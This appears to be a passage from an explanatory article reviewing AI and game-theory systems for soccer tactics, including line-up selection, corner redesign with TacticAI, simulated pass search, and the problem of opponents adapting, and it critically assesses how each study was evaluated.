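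In real soccer, a coach must choose a line-up before seeing the opponent's. In *Optimising Game Tactics for Football*, Beal, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2020) treat this choice as a Bayesian game in which the opponent's type is its style of play. They sorted Premier League teams into four styles using counts of passes, shots, tackles and goals. A program then predicted a team's formation from its last five matches against teams of a similar style. It was right 96% of the time, although the league's teams used 30 formations and the most common accounted for only 21% of line-ups. Beal and colleagues do not report a test on a later season.

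A neural network estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss for each pairing of styles and formations. Let $u(a,b)$ be a team's payoff from line-up $a$ against line-up $b$, let $v(a,b)$ be the opponent's payoff, and let $p(b)$ be the predicted probability of $b$. The team can then choose $a$ by one of three rules:

$$\max_a\sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b),\qquad \min_a\sum_b p(b)\,v(a,b),\qquad \max_a\sum_b p(b)\,[u(a,b)-v(a,b)]$$

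Beal and colleagues call these rules "best response", "spiteful" and "minmax". They say that a win is worth 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. With those payoffs, $u$ and $v$ add up to 2, so all three rules would choose the same line-up. The reported results differ between the rules, so the calculations probably used the chances of winning and losing instead. The minmax rule averages over the line-ups that the model predicts, so despite its name it does not guard against the worst case.

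Once the match starts, the model becomes a stochastic game whose states are the possible scores. At each score, another program estimates which team will score next, if either does, and recommends substitutions that improve the odds. It treats the opponent's formation and style as known and does not model substitutions the opponent might make in response. Beal and colleagues chose not to solve for an equilibrium, partly because a team faces a different opponent each week and each opponent only twice a season.

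In tests on 760 past matches, the best-response rule raised a team's estimated chance of winning by 16.1% on average, and the in-match recommendations improved the odds by up to 3.4%. No team tried the recommendations in a match. The same model chose each line-up and estimated its benefit, so line-ups it overrated were more likely to be chosen and to inflate the reported gain.

Beal and colleagues also compared teams' real formations with the recommended ones, and found that teams that lined up as the spiteful rule advised lost more often than teams close to the other recommendations. This may only mean that weaker teams choose cautious formations, and away teams did follow that rule more often than home teams.

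### Redesigning corners

Corner kicks are easier to analyse than open play because the players have time to take up planned positions. *TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) presents a system for analysing corners, developed at Google DeepMind with Liverpool FC. The system uses a graph network trained on Premier League corners, with each player's position, velocity, height and weight as input. The player who touched the ball first was among the three receivers it rated most likely 78% of the time.

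TacticAI can also suggest new positions and velocities for one team while the other team's stay fixed. On 100 corners that had led to a shot, its changes to the defence lowered the predicted chance of a shot from 75% to 69%. Five experts at Liverpool (three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant) compared 50 suggestions with the original corners, and a majority favoured the suggestion in 45 cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in reality both teams may react to each other. They report no trial in matches, so the study shows only that experts liked the suggestions when the attackers did not respond.

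*Monte Carlo Pass Search for Setpieces* includes the opponent's response in its simulations of corners and free kicks. The program simulates how all 22 players would move for each of about 180 possible deliveries. If it also moves the attackers before the kick, a model trained on real matches places the defenders in response. The study compared the simulated defenders' reactions with tracking data. For every metre that the ball's landing point shifted, real defenders moved about 7.6 centimetres by the time the ball came down, and simulated defenders moved 7.2.

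The program measures each option in *expected goals* (xG), the estimated chance that it leads to a goal. On 249 deliveries from Italy's top league, the best delivery it found was worth 0.0085 xG more than the real one, an improvement of 28%. The improvement came mainly from attackers reaching the ball before the goalkeeper more often. Over a season, it would add up to about 1.4 goals per team.

The study also measured how much a program overestimates the options it chooses. When a single value model both chose the deliveries and scored them, the apparent gain was 0.014 xG. The gain was only 0.004 xG when independently trained models scored the same deliveries. Using the average of five models to choose the delivery nearly eliminated the overestimate, and the 0.0085 figure comes from that version, with a separate set of models doing the scoring. Beal and colleagues did not check their reported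 gains this way.

Simulated defenders still left 33–37% of the attackers near the landing point unmarked, compared with 24.5% in real matches. The value model also leaves out the risk of a counter-attack, which matters because many of the recommended set-ups bring an extra attacker into the penalty area. All the evidence comes from 30 recorded matches, and according to the study, a club could not yet act on a model trained on so few.

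### Searching for better attacks in open play

*TacEleven* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of advice to open play. The system was trained on more than a million recorded actions, each with a short description such as a pass to a named player. Given the last few moments of play and a new description, it generates movement for the ball and all 22 players. A language model then compares several options and picks the one that best fits the coach's instruction. The system can repeat these steps to build a longer attack.

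The system also generates the defenders' movement, so they respond roughly as defenders did in the training matches. But it doesn't search for the defence's best reply, so it may rate a run highly because it has often opened space in the past, even if a prepared defence could easily stop it.

Zhao and colleagues tested TacEleven with questionnaires completed by 36 people, including three experts from the French club AJ Auxerre. For ten well-known failed attacks, participants judged 52.5% of the suggested alternatives to be usable in a real match. A famous failure is probably easier to improve on than an ordinary attack. In a separate test with 50 randomly chosen situations, the three experts rated 34% of single-action suggestions better than what had happened and 41% worse. They rated 41% of the suggested sequences of several actions better and 31% worse. Zhao and colleagues did not try any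 of the suggested attacks in a match.

*Monte Carlo Pass Search* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) uses simulation to judge passes that players have already made. For each pass, the program tries 256 slightly different kicks and 256 very different ones, and generates the players' movement until someone touches the ball. It rates each result by the chance that the passing team will score within ten seconds, minus the chance that its opponent will. A pass that works only when the player kicks it perfectly will have a wide range of ratings.

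This system also simulates opponents' reactions using a model of past movement. Kang and Narasimhan trained and tested it on only seven matches, and its value model ranked situations by the likelihood of a shot less accurately than a simple model that used only the ball's location (an AUC of 0.73 against 0.78). They describe the system as a way to evaluate past passes and did not test whether players could use it to make better ones.

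### Opponents who change their play

All of these systems learn from opponents who did not know anyone would use predictions against them. Once a team acts on a prediction, its opponents have a reason to change how they play, so a prediction that was accurate for past matches may be a poor guide to the next one.

The kicker in the earlier example has seen on film that goalkeepers go left 70% of the time. If they keep doing so, always kicking right should gain him 6.5 percentage points per kick over the safe mix, or about 0.65 goals over ten penalties. But if goalkeepers notice after four kicks and always go right from then on, he gains 0.26 goals on the first four and loses 0.57 on the other six. He ends up 0.31 goals worse off than with the safe mix, even though he was right about the goalkeepers' old habits.

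The kicker could limit the damage by exploiting the habit less. If he always kicked right, goalkeepers might soon become suspicious, because seven right kicks in a row would happen only about 3% of the time with the safe mix. If he instead reduced his left kicks from 38% to 30%, an analyst would need about 280 kicks to have a good chance of detecting the change, but he would gain 1.4 points per kick instead of 6.5.

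A team can wait for an important match before exploiting a weakness, as it might save a rehearsed corner routine. Nashed and Zilberstein found that most research on opponent models either assumes an immediate best response or does not discuss how to respond. Studies also measure the accuracy of predictions much more often than the results of acting on them.

Some weaknesses last even after opponents notice them. A slow defender cannot simply become fast, and a team may keep a predictable formation because it suits its players. Other weaknesses may last because opponents fail to notice the pattern. Nashed and Zilberstein cite research in which people played rock-paper-scissors in exploitable ways that their opponents could not recognise and exploit.

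Adding game theory to a model does not automatically solve the problem. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of every player's actions in 95 matches from Japan's top league. Its method draws inspiration from an equilibrium in which every player responds as well as possible to the others. For players without the ball, the new method favoured a variety of directions, while an older one rated running forward highest in 99% of situations. But the calculation uses what players actually did next, not their best responses, so the values apply only as long as opponents keep playing as they did in those matches.

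Researchers can test an exploiting strategy in a small game by training a new opponent to beat it, but this is harder in larger games. Petran and Edelkamp report that in an earlier version of their game, two agents trained against each other did not settle on a stable strategy.

A soccer club could test a system by following its advice on a random half of its set pieces and checking whether the benefit shrinks as opponents adapt. If the club counted only goals, it would need roughly 14,600 deliveries to detect an improvement of 0.0085 goals per delivery from a starting rate of about 0.031. A team takes about 160 deliveries a season, so the test would take one team more than 90 seasons. Measuring expected goals would take fewer deliveries, but the club would then have to trust that its expected-goals model was still accurate after opponents had changed how they defend.
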